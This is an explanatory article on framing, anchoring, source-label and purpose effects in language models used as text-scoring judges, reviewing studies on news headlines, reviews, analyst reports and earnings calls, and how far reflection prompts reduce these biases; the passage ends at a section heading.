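# Framing effects in language models that score text, and whether reflection removes them

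## What is a framing effect when a language model scores a text?

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone words or introduces content, rather than by the facts in it. Psychologists first measured framing effects in people, who rate the same beef higher when the label gives the percentage of lean meat than when it gives the percentage of fat. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show similar shifts. These shifts matter most when an organisation uses a model to score, rank or classify text, in which case it is called a judge model.

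A judge model receives a text and an instruction, and returns a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

$$E \leftarrow P(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text, $C$ is everything that surrounds it (the instruction, the scale, any background), $\oplus$ joins the two, $P$ is the model and $E$ is the evaluation. $E$ may be a number on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two texts. $P$ is a probability distribution, so the same input can produce a 6 on one run and a 5 on the next.

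In finance, models score news for sentiment, meaning how good or bad it sounds for a company or a price. In a 2024 study, researchers had a model score news about gold and then review its scores. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, describe models that classify, rank and moderate news on platforms before most readers see it. AI developers also have one model grade another's answers, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

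### Framing in people

The best-known demonstration is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another group of 155 read about deaths instead. They were told that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although A and C both mean that 200 people live and 400 die.

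Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the reference point people use to judge an outcome. When people read how many will be "saved", they tend to compare the outcome with 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain. When they read how many will "die", they tend to compare it with no deaths and count each victim as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost affects their judgement less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore does not seem three times as good as saving 200, which favours the certain option, and 600 deaths do not seem 1.5 times as bad as 400, which favours the gamble.

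The effect is not always so dramatic. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, gave both versions of a slightly modified disease problem to the same people. The sure option drew 71 percent when the outcomes were gains and 55 percent when they were losses, so the majority preference did not flip. (Those figures cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question.)

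In attribute framing, a person rates one thing after reading a description that gives one of its properties in either positive or negative terms. This is closer to scoring a text than choosing between gambles is. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated beef higher when it was described as "75% lean" than when it was described as "25% fat", and the gap shrank when they tasted the meat.

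In all these cases the two descriptions are logically equivalent, but in news framing they often are not. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* separates equivalence framing, which puts the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which selects different facts that are equally true. For example, one report on a new mine might lead with its effect on jobs and another with its effect on the river. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, made a similar distinction in 902,111 French headlines, measuring loaded or threatening wording separately from each outlet's selection of stories.

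Tests of a judge model need to separate differences in wording from differences in the facts selected, because two texts that select different facts may deserve different scores. Real headlines can mix the two. "300 fall ill" and "300 of 90,000 visitors fall ill" differ in tone, but the first also omits the total number of visitors. A strict test of framing therefore keeps the facts being judged the same in both versions.

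### Where the frame sits

A frame can be in the text itself, in information attached to the text, or in the scoring question. Suppose a mining company lays off 8 percent of its staff. The headline can read "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff" or "Miner keeps 92 percent of its staff". The operator can also leave the headline alone and attach a label that names a different newspaper, or a note about what the score is for. Or the operator can change the question from "How damaging is this news?" to "How encouraging is this news?" and reverse the scale to match. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the headline belongs to $x$, while the attached information and the question belong to $C$. An operator can standardise the question, but the text usually comes from somebody else.

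Anchoring, which is closely related to framing, occurs when a number or label seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for it with two versions of a management task. In the control version, the model chooses what share of a budget to spend, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The treatment version begins with a question, such as whether the manager intends to spend more than 87 percent. The test generator supplies the 87, which has no basis in the task.

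### How to measure it

The basic tool is the paired test: score the same content under two frames and take the difference.

$$\text{framing effect} = \text{mean score under frame A} - \text{mean score under frame B}$$

Psychologists use the same measure for people. *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, a pilot study of people on the autism spectrum, measures the attribute framing effect as the mean difference between ratings from 1 to 6 under positive and negative wording.

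In an invented example, a judge model scores company news for sentiment from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). Frame A is "Miner keeps 92 percent of its staff" and frame B is "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff". Five runs under A give 6, 5, 6, 6 and 5, a mean of 5.6. Five runs under B give 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4, a mean of 4.2. The framing effect is the difference between the means, 1.4 points. A single run of each headline could have given a gap of 0, 1 or 2. With five runs each, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) is about 0.3, so random variation is a poor explanation for a gap of 1.4.

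That establishes something about one story. To learn how the model treats company news in general, the tester needs more stories. Here are six, also invented, with five runs per headline:

| Story | Mean, positive frame | Mean, negative frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts | 5.6 | 4.2 | +1.4 |
| Loan defaults | 5.0 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| Late deliveries | 6.2 | 5.2 | +1.0 |
| Product recall | 3.8 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
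| Customer complaints | 7.0 | 6.2 | +0.8 |
| Shop closures | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The average effect is 0.5 points, but it varies so much between stories that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, which includes zero. An analyst who treated the thirty pairs of runs as independent measurements would get an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and conclude that there is an effect. That interval is too narrow because runs on the same story are not independent. The five runs on the job cuts, for example, all share whatever is peculiar to that story. Four times as many stories would halve the standard error, which is now 0.28. Twenty times as many runs on the same stories would reduce it only to about 0.25, assuming the other headlines vary from run to run as much as the first one did.

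So the number of events in a study matters more than the number of model calls. Zhou and Zhang's headline experiment made 16,591 valid calls, with five runs per headline and task, but its matched headlines cover 60 events, and they warn that their averages have no event-level confidence intervals. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, similarly warns that 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on models are model calls nested within test items, not independent samples.

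Rewording a text adds noise to a model's judgments even when no frame is intended. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing framed scenarios with plain paraphrases. The models chose between two options, so the paper measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed. Retelling a scenario to bring out a particular moral value flipped between 36 and 47 percent of decisions in three small open models, but plain paraphrases also flipped 18 to 22 percent. More vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. This noise affects a difference in mean scores less, because random changes tend to cancel across many stories. However, a framing effect can also cancel out in the mean if the frame raises half the scores and lowers the other half.

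### When a shift is a bias

A framing effect counts as a bias only if the frame carries no information about the property being scored. Logically equivalent frames can still carry different information because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, speakers do not choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before. Similarly, a doctor who quotes an 85 percent survival rate rather than a 15 percent death rate may be hinting that the treatment beats the alternatives, and a patient can reasonably infer this from the doctor's wording.

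Random assignment breaks that link. When an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which wording to use, the wording says nothing about the treatment. The participant may not know about the coin, however, and neither does a judge model, so a shift in the laboratory may come from a habit that works well on ordinary text. McKenzie and colleagues go further and argue that typical framing effects are neither errors in the laboratory nor mistakes outside it. I would not extend that defence very far

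 to judge models whose input comes from people with a stake in the score. A press office will write "keeps 92 percent" whatever the comparison would show, and a score that rises with the wording rewards the press office.

A frame can be relevant to one property a model is scoring but not to another. Zhou and Zhang had models rate both how misleading a headline was and how severe the event was. Emotional wording can make a headline more misleading, so a higher rating there may be correct, but it cannot make the event more severe. Similarly, a newspaper's name is relevant to whether a claim is likely to be true, because of the newspaper's record, but not to whether the article is clear.

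Some tests avoid the difficulty by using questions with a known answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tests framing on simple numerical comparisons where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", so a consistent shift in one direction must be error. The effects of anchors are harder to classify. Bose found that anchors had no effect on a model's answers about facts it had learned, but almost completely determined its answers about invented quantities. Since the anchor was the only clue to an invented quantity, relying on it could be either bias or good sense. Human ratings don't settle what a model should do either. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025) leaves open whether models should reproduce human framing effects or be free of them.

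### What "reflection" can mean

Reflection is any prompt that asks a model to check its own judgement for error or bias. Reflection procedures give the model quite different things to work with, so a result for one may not hold for another.

An advance warning is a description of a bias and an instruction to avoid it, both given before the model scores the text. An example is an instruction to ignore whether a headline gives the number of staff who stay or the number who go. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. It is not in itself a check for bias, and it becomes reflection only if the model is prompted to examine its own judgement.

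In a second look, the model receives its first judgement after scoring, with a request to review and revise it. The old score is now part of the input and can act as an anchor, so the model may revise too little. The model can also overcorrect, by going past the unbiased judgement or changing a judgement that was already right.

Independent rescoring means scoring the text again in a fresh run that does not include the first score. It is a useful comparison because it involves no reflection. Scores vary between runs, so an unusually high one will probably fall on a second attempt whether or not anyone mentions bias. Reflection should be credited only with improvement beyond what independent rescoring produces.

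The paired test applies here too, because a model can revise its scores without reducing the framing effect. Suppose a second look lowers the miner's score from 5.6 to 5.1 under frame A and from 4.2 to 3.7 under frame B. The gap is still 1.4 points, even though the model changed both scores and may have written a thoughtful paragraph about loaded wording. A smaller gap alone would not show that the second look improved the scoring, since a model that gave every story a 5 would have no framing effect but would be useless as a judge.

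Reflection led few people to change their ratings in a framing study by McKenzie and colleagues. Participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave the two descriptions different ratings. The researchers then showed them the descriptions side by side, explained that only the framing differed, and invited changes. Only 15 percent of participants changed anything, and another 2 percent did after reading arguments for and against consistency. These participants had seen both frames, whereas a judge model reviewing its score for "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff" usually has only that headline in its input. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people facing a decision are also normally unaware of the alternative frames.

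### Events the model already knows

Tests on real news carry a further risk called look-ahead bias, which inflates results when a researcher tests a model on events whose outcomes were in its training data. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a model with a cutoff in late 2025 scores a gold story from early 2024, its training data may include what the gold price did next, and its score may reflect that price rather than the article. A second look could then seem to improve the score by giving the model another chance to recall the outcome. Researchers can avoid this by using events from after the cutoff, or invented ones. Zhou and Zhang included 30 synthetic events beside their 30 real ones and also probed six models for knowledge of the underlying facts. Awareness ranged from 7.3 to 24.7 percent, and they treat contamination as a limitation of their results.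 Famous experiments pose a similar problem. Bose notes that training data contains detailed descriptions of them, including the expected results, so a model that picks the sure option when lives are "saved" may be repeating a textbook. Bose therefore also ran the disease problem as a story about fictional logistics failures.

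## How far does the wording of a text move its score?

Changing the wording of a headline can move a model's rating by most of a point on a five-point scale. In a study of Chinese news, Zhou and Zhang counted how often outlets use loaded wording, then measured how far it shifts the ratings of four models.

The count covers 63,926 headlines that Xinhua, China News Service and Jingchu Net published between January and September 2026. Coders rated each headline on five levels, from plain description up to several kinds of manipulation at once. The two highest levels, which start at suspense or threat, made up 6.8 percent of headlines at Xinhua, 10.1 percent at China News Service and 17.2 percent at Jingchu Net. Their share was 25.2 percent in health news and 7.3 percent in finance. Milder devices were much more common. Startling numbers appeared in 20.7 percent of headlines, and the coders found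 no device in only 36.1 percent.

### Five versions of one headline

For each of their 60 real and synthetic events, Zhou and Zhang wrote a plain headline and four variants. One had a negative verb, one had emotional wording and an approximate number, one had a positive slant, and one restated the plain headline in the passive voice. In an invented example of the emotional variant, "Fire at textile plant injures 48 workers" might become "Horror blaze rips through textile plant, around 50 hurt". Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was.

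The table shows how far the severity rating moved from its value under the plain headline. The last column gives the percentage by which the bias shrank when the models also received the article body.

| Model | Emotional wording | Positive wording | Gap between the two | Reduction with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 1.40 | 80% |
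| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 1.23 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 1.05 | 64% |

A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the gap of 1.40 for Dots is 35 percent of the full range. Suppose a platform sends every event rated 4 or higher to a human editor, and Dots rates an event 3.3 from the plain headline. With typical shifts, the rating would be about 4.2 from the emotional headline and about 2.8 from the positive one, so only the emotional headline would send the event to the editor.

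The article body removed most of the bias. MiMo improved least, with a 54 percent reduction. If that reduction applies to the emotional headline, about 0.35 points of its 0.76-point shift remain. By the same calculation, Dots would have 0.18 points left, although it started with the larger shift.

That reduction also suggests that some of the bias comes from missing information. A model given only a headline must estimate how bad the event was, and alarming words are weak evidence of severity, since journalists presumably use them more often for worse events. The approximate number adds to the uncertainty. Once the article supplies the facts, the model no longer has to rely on the alarming words or the approximate number, so the shift that remains is harder to justify.

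### Severity and misleadingness

According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a valid judge model must change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict, and keep it when the edit does not.

By that standard, the severity shifts in the table are a bias, but a loaded headline may deserve a higher rating for misleadingness. DeepSeek rated the headline with a negative verb 1.06 points more misleading than the plain one. The difference was 0.85 points for Dots, 0.70 for MiMo and 0.33 for LongCat.

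Two findings suggest that much of this second shift is justified. First, all four models also rated the positive headline as more misleading than the plain one, even though it lowered their severity ratings. A model that merely reacted to negative words would have rated it as less misleading. Second, the models agreed with human readers. When twenty people rated the headlines about real events, the negative verb raised their misleadingness ratings by 0.76 points, which is within the models' range. This agreement is good evidence because a headline misleads through its effect on readers. These readers did not rate severity, so their ratings are not evidence about the severity shift.

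Zhou and Zhang also tested 29 pairs of headlines that outlets had published, one objective and one manipulative. DeepSeek rated the manipulative headlines 1.32 points more misleading but the events only 0.19 points more severe. Dots rated the headlines 0.76 points more misleading and the events 0.54 points more severe. DeepSeek therefore separated how misleading a headline was from how severe the event was better than Dots did, which is what an operator would want. The severity shifts for these pairs were smaller than those for the emotional headlines that Zhou and Zhang wrote themselves.

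A judge model could pass the severity test by ignoring wording altogether, but it would then miss wording that matters. Chen and colleagues found this problem in seven judge models that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They measured two rates:

$$S = \text{share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \text{share of meaningful edits that change the verdict}$$

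Chen and colleagues found that, at settings where $S$ was at least 0.90, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. The judges detected edits that made a claim cover more cases more often than edits that made its wording firmer, for instance by deleting "may", with a difference in $R$ of about 12 percentage points.

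### How firm the headline results are

Zhou and Zhang's averages have no event-level confidence intervals, but their human ratings allow a rough guess at how wide those intervals might be. The reported effect size implies that the human shift had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across events. If the models' severity shifts vary as much across 60 events, the 95 percent interval around each average is about ±0.3 points. The intervals for emotional wording would then all be far from zero, but the interval for LongCat's shift of −0.34 from positive wording would barely exclude zero.

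Recall of the real events is unlikely to explain the results. The ratings for real and synthetic events moved in parallel, and a preliminary test found no sign that models knew 11 of the 30 real ones. But all the headlines and all four models are Chinese, and the effects may be larger or smaller for other headlines and models.

Several variants also change more than one thing at once. The emotional headline alters the tone and makes the number less exact, so its 0.65 to 0.88 points cannot be credited to tone alone. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) built materials that could separate such features, using 540 versions of 60 English news articles. Each version changes only the evaluative words, the prominence of the people and organisations involved, or the order of the information, and a validation step checked that the facts stayed the same. Liu used these articles to test whether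 models could detect and undo a frame, so nobody yet knows how much each feature moves a score.

### Product reviews, with people as the comparison

*WildFrame* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) compares models with people on a much larger scale, using 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each sentence. For example, a sentence about winning a prize gained a clause about losing friends on the way. Five people then judged whether each full sentence was positive or negative overall, and the models did the same.

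Both people and models changed their verdict more often when the text added something positive to a bad experience than when it added a complaint to a good one. Among the first eight models, only GPT-4o departed from this pattern. A revised version of the study covers eleven models and compares each one's verdicts with the human votes, sentence by sentence. The correlation was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 (the lowest of the eleven), 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. At 0.61, the model's verdicts account for a little over a third of the variation in human votes. But five votes per sentence are a noisy measure, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average reader would have a correlation below 1.

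This test is looser than the headline experiment because the added clause introduces a new fact as well as a new tone, so the size of the shift alone is a poor measure of bias.

A further check by Lior and colleagues comes closer to testing wording alone. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, paraphrased the expanded sentences without changing their content, and fewer than 30 percent of the models' positive and negative labels changed. When Gemini instead wrote a new clause with different content, about 55 percent of the labels changed, so wording had an effect, but a smaller one than content. Paraphrasing changed some labels to neutral and others to the opposite label, which looks more like noise than a consistent push in one direction.

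The disagreements between people and GPT-5-mini are more useful for judging bias. In one review, a customer loved a pot but found it a bit too small. All five people called the review positive, while the model based its rating on the complaint. The model also differed from people on grave subjects. When a text about childhood trauma ended with hope about resilience, people's ratings followed the ending and the model's followed the trauma. A company that used such a model to score its product reviews might therefore mark down good reviews for minor reservations.

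### Opinions inside financial reports

Financial documents often contain the writer's verdict as well as the facts. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how far models follow that verdict. The researchers collected 8,868 stock analysts' reports, each about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and asked models to rate each company as bullish, neutral or bearish. The first sentence of each report states the analyst's rating. The researchers kept that sentence, deleted it, or replaced the rating with a false one. A stated rating is closer to an anchor than to a frame.

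GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst on 87.4 percent of reports with the sentence deleted and 94.6 percent with it left in. For the small open model Mistral-7B, agreement rose from 78.8 to 96.4 percent. Some of that increase could be reasonable deference to an expert.

The false ratings are more revealing, because the rest of the report was written to support a different conclusion. GPT-5.1 gave the false rating for 33.5 percent of reports and GPT-4.1 for 48.8 percent. A few of these matches would have happened anyway, but GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on only 12.6 percent of reports when it saw no rating. Its ordinary disagreements can therefore explain at most 12.6 of the 33.5 points, and the false sentence must account for at least about 21. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 38 points. Gemma 7B gave the false rating for only 11.5 percent of reports, which its ordinary disagreements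 could explain.

The analysts whose opinions the models followed were usually wrong. They rated 72 percent of the companies bullish and only 0.3 percent bearish. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with later stock returns, which they classed as bullish in about 30 percent of cases, neutral in 40 percent and bearish in 30 percent. The analysts were right 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 33.0 percent with their ratings and 33.6 percent without them. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40 percent. The study is good evidence that models copy opinions, but it can't show how much copying reduces the accuracy of a model that can predict returns.

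### Summaries that change the sentiment

The wording can also change before a judge model sees the text, for example when one model summarises a long document and another scores the summary. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 21.86 percent of cases.

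In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and custom home pages but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary kept a few words of praise and most of the complaints. The label changed from neutral to negative, although nothing in the summary was false.

Very few interview summaries reversed the sentiment. Most changes were to or from neutral, and they often cancelled out. In the Amazon reviews, GPT-3.5 made 7.9 percent of texts more positive and 8.1 percent more negative. An operator who checked only the average sentiment would see almost no change, even though 16 percent of the reviews had changed label. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less balanced. It turned 21.2 percent of the reviews from positive to neutral, which would lower the average.

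These four models are old, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully. The 21.86 percent figure also includes any inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini, the judge model in this study. If it labels a borderline text neutral on one reading and negative on the next, the change is attributed to the summary. Alessa and colleagues measured the labels, not a later score, so the effect on a judge model's rating is an inference.

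Asking a model to rewrite a text neutrally does not reliably remove its framing. In Liu's experiment, three models rewrote the slanted articles with instructions to minimise the framing and preserve the facts. The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts, but reversed only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the edits that had created the slant. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to undo. A judge model given these rewrites would still be scoring text that kept most of the original framing.

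### The newest models

No one appears to have published paired tests of text scoring on the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The closest recent work is on choices and advice.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same probabilities to seven models as gains or as losses. With conversational prompts, two answers disagreed 7.12 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 34.32 percent when it differed, so random variation between runs can explain only a small part of the disagreement between wordings.

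*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether extra information reduces framing effects, as the article body did with headlines. Each model chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening up to four of seven information cards. In most models, the cards narrowed the gap between choices made under gain wording and loss wording. But in the balanced comparison, the gap was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to this kind of framing. The newest models may therefore be less affected by framing than the ones Zhou and Zhang tested, but results about gambles may not apply to scores.

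Looking only at a model's choices can miss an effect of wording that its scores would show. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on an edited task with a certain option and a risky one. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, whichever wording it received, but the wording strongly affected the probabilities it assigned to the options.

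## How far do the source, the purpose and the wording of the question move a score?

The named author, the stated purpose of the score, the wording of the question and any earlier score left in the prompt can each change the score a model gives the same text. In published tests, the shifts range from 0.05 points out of ten to the full length of the scale. The largest occurred when the named author seemed unlikely to hold the view in the text.

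### The source

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, gave four language models a series of statements, told them who had written each one, and asked how far they agreed with it. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to labour rights, 4,800 in all. Each then rated all 4,800 from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no source. In the others it attributed the statement to an unspecified language model, one of the four models, "a person", or a person from France, China or the US.

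When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of rater and writer. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, 6.2 points out of 100. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

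International politics covers only three of the 24 topics, but it accounts for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop. On the other 21 topics, the drop averages about 3.6 points. Within international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.2 points on the war in Ukraine and rose by 1.2 points on the war in Gaza. Each topic has the same number of statements, so the drop on the third topic, Taiwan, works out to roughly 51 points.

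DeepSeek gave a statement by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state 85 out of 100 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave 95 to a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare, but 0 when the same statement was attributed to "a person from the USA", because it did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale chose these ratings as illustrations, and the typical shift is far smaller.

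Germani and Spitale argue that the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to hold, rather than out of hostility to Chinese people. The American example and the rise on Gaza both fit that explanation. The prompt may have encouraged the habit by naming the author and then asking the model to rate "your agreement", which a model could take as a question about whether the text suits its author. They also suggest that developers may have trained models to mirror official positions on sensitive subjects. Whatever the cause, an operator who wanted to know how good the argument was would have received a score of 0.

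The percentages above come from the May 2025 preprint. *Science Advances* published the study that November, and its abstract, reproduced in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, gives the same number of statements and ratings and the same direction of effect. According to the university's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75 percent on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan.

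A source's name can be fair evidence of whether a factual claim is true. Bayes' rule gives how much it should change the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{source reports it} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{source reports it} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a claim about a leaking dam at a mine starts with odds of 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent. A careful newspaper would print the claim with probability 0.6 if true and 0.06 if false. The ratio is 10, so the newspaper's name raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. A rumour site would print it with probability 0.6 if true and 0.3 if false. That ratio is 2, so the site's name raises the odds only to 2 to 19, or about 10 percent.

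The statements in Germani and Spitale's study were mostly opinions about the right policy, and an author's nationality has little bearing on whether such an opinion is sound. If it matters at all, it may well count in favor of someone who argues against their own government's position. People often give such a person's view extra weight, since loyalty and social pressure cannot explain it, but DeepSeek gave it less weight.

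### Names on a document

Labels move scores much less when the question is about the quality of the writing. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) submitted four documents he had written to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked the writing in each document out of ten, 152 times per filename, for a total of 10,944 marks. With Sonnet and Gemini, a document "from Chen" scored about 0.05 points lower on average than the same document "from Sergey". GPT-6.1 Sol showed no difference.

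Those averages combine larger shifts in opposite directions. Gemini marked a book extract 0.35 points lower when it came from Chen rather than Sergey, but marked an exam answer 0.24 points higher. Sonnet gave the exam answer 0.75 points more under Claude's name than under a rival model's, and the book extract 0.56 points less. Each mean comes from 152 runs, so random variation cannot explain these gaps. But four documents are too few to show what determines the direction of the shift. Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by language models and again found that the label's effect depended on the text.

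The label's effect also depended on how the model received it. When Popov placed the filename and the exam answer together in the prompt, Claude's name raised the average mark Sonnet gave from 3.56 to 4.25. The same label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened the document as an uploaded file.

Popov may have found smaller effects than Germani and Spitale because he asked about writing quality, not because his models are much newer. A name doesn't create an expectation about the quality of a chess report the way a nationality does about views on Taiwan.

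Studies disagree on whether models favor text that carries their own name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on each of four criteria when it carried their own label rather than another's. In Germani and Spitale's study, however, three of the four models agreed less with statements when the prompt named the model itself as the author.

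### The purpose

An operator may tell a model what a score is for simply to give it context. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested how this affects financial sentiment scores. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with analysts. The sample covered companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from January 2022 to December 2024. The model scored each company's business sentiment for a given month on a scale from −1 to 1. A second version of the prompt added one sentence stating that the score would later help predict stock returns for that month.

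A different score under the second prompt would not by itself be a bias. Someone who knows that a score will be used to predict returns might reasonably pay more attention to sales forecasts and less to the managers' cheerful tone. But the model might also draw on what it remembers about the stock. Cao and colleagues could separate these two explanations because GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff, 1 October 2023, falls inside the sample. Closer attention to the transcript should improve predictions on both sides of the cutoff, while memory can improve only those before it.

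Each month they ranked the companies by score and calculated the return from buying the top fifth and betting against the bottom fifth.

| Prompt | Average monthly return before the cutoff | Average monthly return after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Purpose not stated | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

Before the cutoff, the added sentence was worth nearly half a percentage point a month, or almost six points a year. An analyst testing a trading strategy on past data would have taken that for a real improvement. After the cutoff it was worth almost nothing, which suggests that the earlier gain came from look-ahead bias rather than from the model reading the text better.

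A regression that allowed for each company's exposure to the market gave the same result. The coefficient on the difference between the two scores was 0.68 before the cutoff and 0.00 after it. The scores from the plain prompt predicted returns about equally well in both periods, so they show no sign of the problem. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had the model score competitive pressure to predict earnings, and when they used Gemini 2.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini.

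The small number of months limits the precision of these results. The sample has 16,758 company-months, but they span only about 21 months before the cutoff and 15 after it, and stocks tend to move together within a month. The test for a change at the cutoff gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A more direct example comes from GPT-5, which reasons in writing before it answers. Cao and colleagues asked it to score First Republic, an American bank, for the month ending 28 April 2023. The bank had lost a large share of its deposits, and regulators seized it on 1 May. When the prompt did not state the purpose, GPT-5 described the managers' tone on a call held a week before the seizure as cautiously optimistic and gave a score of 0.3. When the prompt did, GPT-5 mentioned the 1 May failure in its reasoning and gave −0.55. The lower score was a better guide to the bank's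 future but a less accurate measure of the call.

A hint about the purpose was enough to produce the effect. Cao and colleagues took the prompt that didn't state the purpose and put a short exchange before it, in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model replied that they sometimes do. Nothing connected this exchange to the scoring task. The coefficient before the cutoff was 0.71, about the same as when the prompt stated the purpose. An analyst who discusses a trading idea and then scores transcripts in the same conversation has therefore already revealed the purpose, even if the scoring prompt leaves it out.

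### Asking the model to ignore what happened next

Cao and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with an instruction. They kept the sentence about returns and asked the model to choose the score it thought would best predict returns. They then asked it to find places where this score relied on knowledge of the stock's later performance and correct for each one. This is a form of reflection within a single answer.

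The coefficient before the cutoff fell from 0.68 to 0.37, a reduction of about 45 percent. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.21 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.79. The instruction could have done anything from removing the effect completely to not reducing it, although the best estimate is a partial reduction.

Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model's knowledge of a stock's history is spread across the same parameters it uses to read the transcript, so an instruction cannot switch off that knowledge separately. A model that tries to correct for hindsight also has to work out how much hindsight there was. GPT-5 happened to mention the date of First Republic's failure, but a model can give a gloomier reading of a transcript without mentioning any later event, and then there is nothing in its written reasoning to correct.

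The instruction was also flawed because it first asked for the score that best predicts returns. This repeated the purpose and produced a number that could anchor the final answer. A simpler request to ignore later events might work better, but Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models continued to recall economic data after being told not to use it.

### Consequences and readers

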